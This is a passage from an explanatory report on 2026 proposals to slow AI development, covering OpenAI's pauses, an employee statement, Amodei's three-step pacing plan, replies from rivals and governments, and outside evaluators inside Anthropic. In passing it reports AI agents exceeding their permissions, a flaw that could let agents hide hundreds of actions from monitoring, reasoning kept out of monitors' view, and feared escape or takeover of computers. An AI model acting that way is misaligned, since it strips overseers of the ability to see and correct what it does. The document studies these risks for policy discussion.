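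The September pause led to a lasting restriction and a set of repairs in less than two weeks. The number of new flaws is less reassuring because it suggests that more remain, and a more capable model may find them first.

Outsiders had checked only part of this. On 22 October METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported vulnerabilities they had found earlier that year in a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One of them could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but neither organisation had verified this.

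In late September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. Shelving a release keeps a model from customers, but the model stays on the company's computers, and the incidents that led to the two pauses had happened during OpenAI's own testing and training.

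All these halts were much narrower than the pause requested in 2023. Each covered one company for days or weeks, and the company decided when to resume. They also came after something had gone wrong, whereas the biologists of 1974 stopped before any accident. Still, OpenAI stopped valuable work without an agreement that its competitors would do the same. This weakens the claim that competition makes it impossible for a company to pause, but it does not show that a company could stop for six months.

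### What the employees asked for

On 28 July, between the first incident and OpenAI's account of its pause, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (the frontier being the most advanced AI models). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results.

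The number of signatures rose quickly. The Next Web reported 1,134 in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later gave the total as 1,324. Fortune (2026) listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

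The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI research. These might include a register of chips, like the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, or a way for inspectors to tell what a data centre is doing. The signatories did not yet ask anyone to slow down, whereas a moratorium would stop the work whether or not anyone could verify that it had stopped.

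Developing the tools first makes sense because a government that discovers an urgent reason to slow AI development may not have years to invent them. But the statement set no deadline for the tools and no condition for using them, so a company could support it without changing its plans.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defined the idea more clearly. A government paces the frontier by influencing when developers in its territory build AI above a specified level of capability. The project thought it might be good to start with rules in one country instead of waiting for an international agreement.

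Suppose developers will reach a dangerous level of capability in 12 months, but adequate safeguards will take 24. If all developers stop for six months and then continue at full speed, they will still reach that level six months before the safeguards are ready. If they all work at half speed instead, they will reach it just as the safeguards are ready. As with Bostrom's differential technological development, this works only if the limit does not also slow research on safeguards.

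### Amodei's three steps

Amodei (2026) went further than the employees' statement that September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that the July incident had shown how badly a large group of agents could behave. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over large numbers of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not derive this estimate from any measurement.

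He proposed three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

1. Each leading developer would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments and would report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
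3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Developers would keep building better models but take enough time to make each one safe, and evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models could deceive people and attack computers, he thought an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. This is a fair point about laboratory research, but the 2023 letter asked for shared safety rules and outside audits, and companies could have used the time to start arranging those with the models they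 had.

The second step is difficult because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce. If Anthropic and OpenAI privately agreed to delay their next models by six months, a court might treat the agreement as a cartel, whatever their motives. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Because laws take time, he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

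He did not say how anyone would measure the rate of progress. The first concrete example was Anthropic's promise in November to wait 14 days before letting a new model work on its successors. If a company finished a new model every 60 days, such a wait could lengthen the cycle by at most about a quarter, and by much less if its researchers kept working with older models during the wait.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published that month, asked for legislation that would set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human control. The law would also require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators.

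### Replies from rivals and governments

Altman replied that he agreed with Amodei and that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI in recent weeks. He promised to admit outside evaluators on similar terms, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could choose not to release new capabilities. Withholding releases is a much smaller concession than slowing research, because an unreleased model can still help to build its successor and can still escape from a test.

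Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, was more hostile to his rivals' warnings. In July, on the day Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' statement, Zuckerberg complained that the other laboratories' discourse was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta had also just joined Nvidia, Microsoft and others in a letter supporting open-weight models, which are hard to reconcile with pacing because nobody can withdraw the copies once they are released.

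President Trump refused to slow AI development, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto's commentary on the essay. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance.

The newspaper had some grounds for this. Amodei wanted China to cooperate on safety, but he also wanted the United States to deny it advanced chips and chip-making equipment. He said a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. These aims are consistent from an American point of view, because a larger lead gives American companies more time to be careful. But they give China little reason to accept a limit on its own companies, since it would be agreeing to stay behind.

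Although Trump had refused a slowdown, he accepted something close to Amodei's first step. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee at each company to oversee the work. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes the accord as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. It is voluntary, no court can enforce it, and it does not oblige a board to stop training a model that an auditor reports is unsafe.

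A few days earlier, after a state visit by Xi Jinping, the White House had announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, which Washington called the Super Intelligence Dialogue and Beijing called the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack by the other. Unlike the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, it does not limit either country's research or let either inspect the other's data centres.

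### Whose interests a slowdown would serve

Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down, the company was ahead in the race, had made a profit for two consecutive quarters, and was preparing to sell shares to the public with talk of a $30 trillion market. If every company slows by the same amount, the leader stays in front. Warnings that a product is almost too powerful to control may also attract investors. Alberto reported that some people read Amodei's essay as a marketing ploy ahead of the share sale, though Alberto chose to take Amodei's concerns at face value.

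Altman's support is only partial evidence against this suspicion. According to Karpf, OpenAI was behind Anthropic, so a shared limit on the pace of development would make it harder for OpenAI to catch up. But Alberto thought the two companies dominated the most advanced work, and a limit that protected Anthropic from OpenAI would also protect both from other competitors.

In November, Amodei wrote that federal law should generally set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and that obeying it should not protect companies from lawsuits over the harm they cause. A company that mainly wanted protection from regulators would have asked for the opposite. He also wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", as quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

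Karpf agreed with Amodei that commercial competition can push companies to neglect safety, and accepted that Amodei's concern might be genuine, but he objected to letting the industry decide its own pace. Anthropic's decision in 2026 supports his objection. The company dropped its pledge to pause when it came to think that keeping the pledge might help its rivals, a choice that even a sincere company can make. Self-interest is therefore a good reason to write a rule into law and have someone else enforce it, but it does not make the rule a bad one.

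### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic took its first step on 15 October. It gave six people from METR company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as its own risk-assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the company designs its models.

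METR can publish its findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and the company cannot veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information only in a few narrow categories defined in advance. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

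The right to publish is the most valuable part of the arrangement, and it was not guaranteed. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Some trade secrets also matter for safety. For example, if a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that monitors could not read, an evaluator barred from studying the design might overestimate how well the monitoring worked.

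Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that large banks get whole teams of rotating examiners, and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". In comments collected in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he called the arrangement a pilot, though he preferred it to nothing. Bank examiners also have legal authority. Forrest's 1989 plan for nanotechnology would also have stationed inspectors at the main development centres, but they would have worked for a government agency. Anthropic chose its own evaluators, who can report a dangerous training run but cannot order the company to stop it.

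By November thezvi thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was giving evaluators everything "employee-like access" had implied, partly because both had intellectual property to protect. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and be open about what they withheld.

OpenAI and Anthropic both still say they would stop in some circumstances. In September OpenAI promised to slow or stop work on any system it found it could not sufficiently safeguard. Amodei wrote in November that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", but that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He did not explain how the company would determine this, as thezvi pointed out. Anthropic's 2023 policy tied a halt to abilities the company could test for, whereas this promise depends on what its leaders believe.
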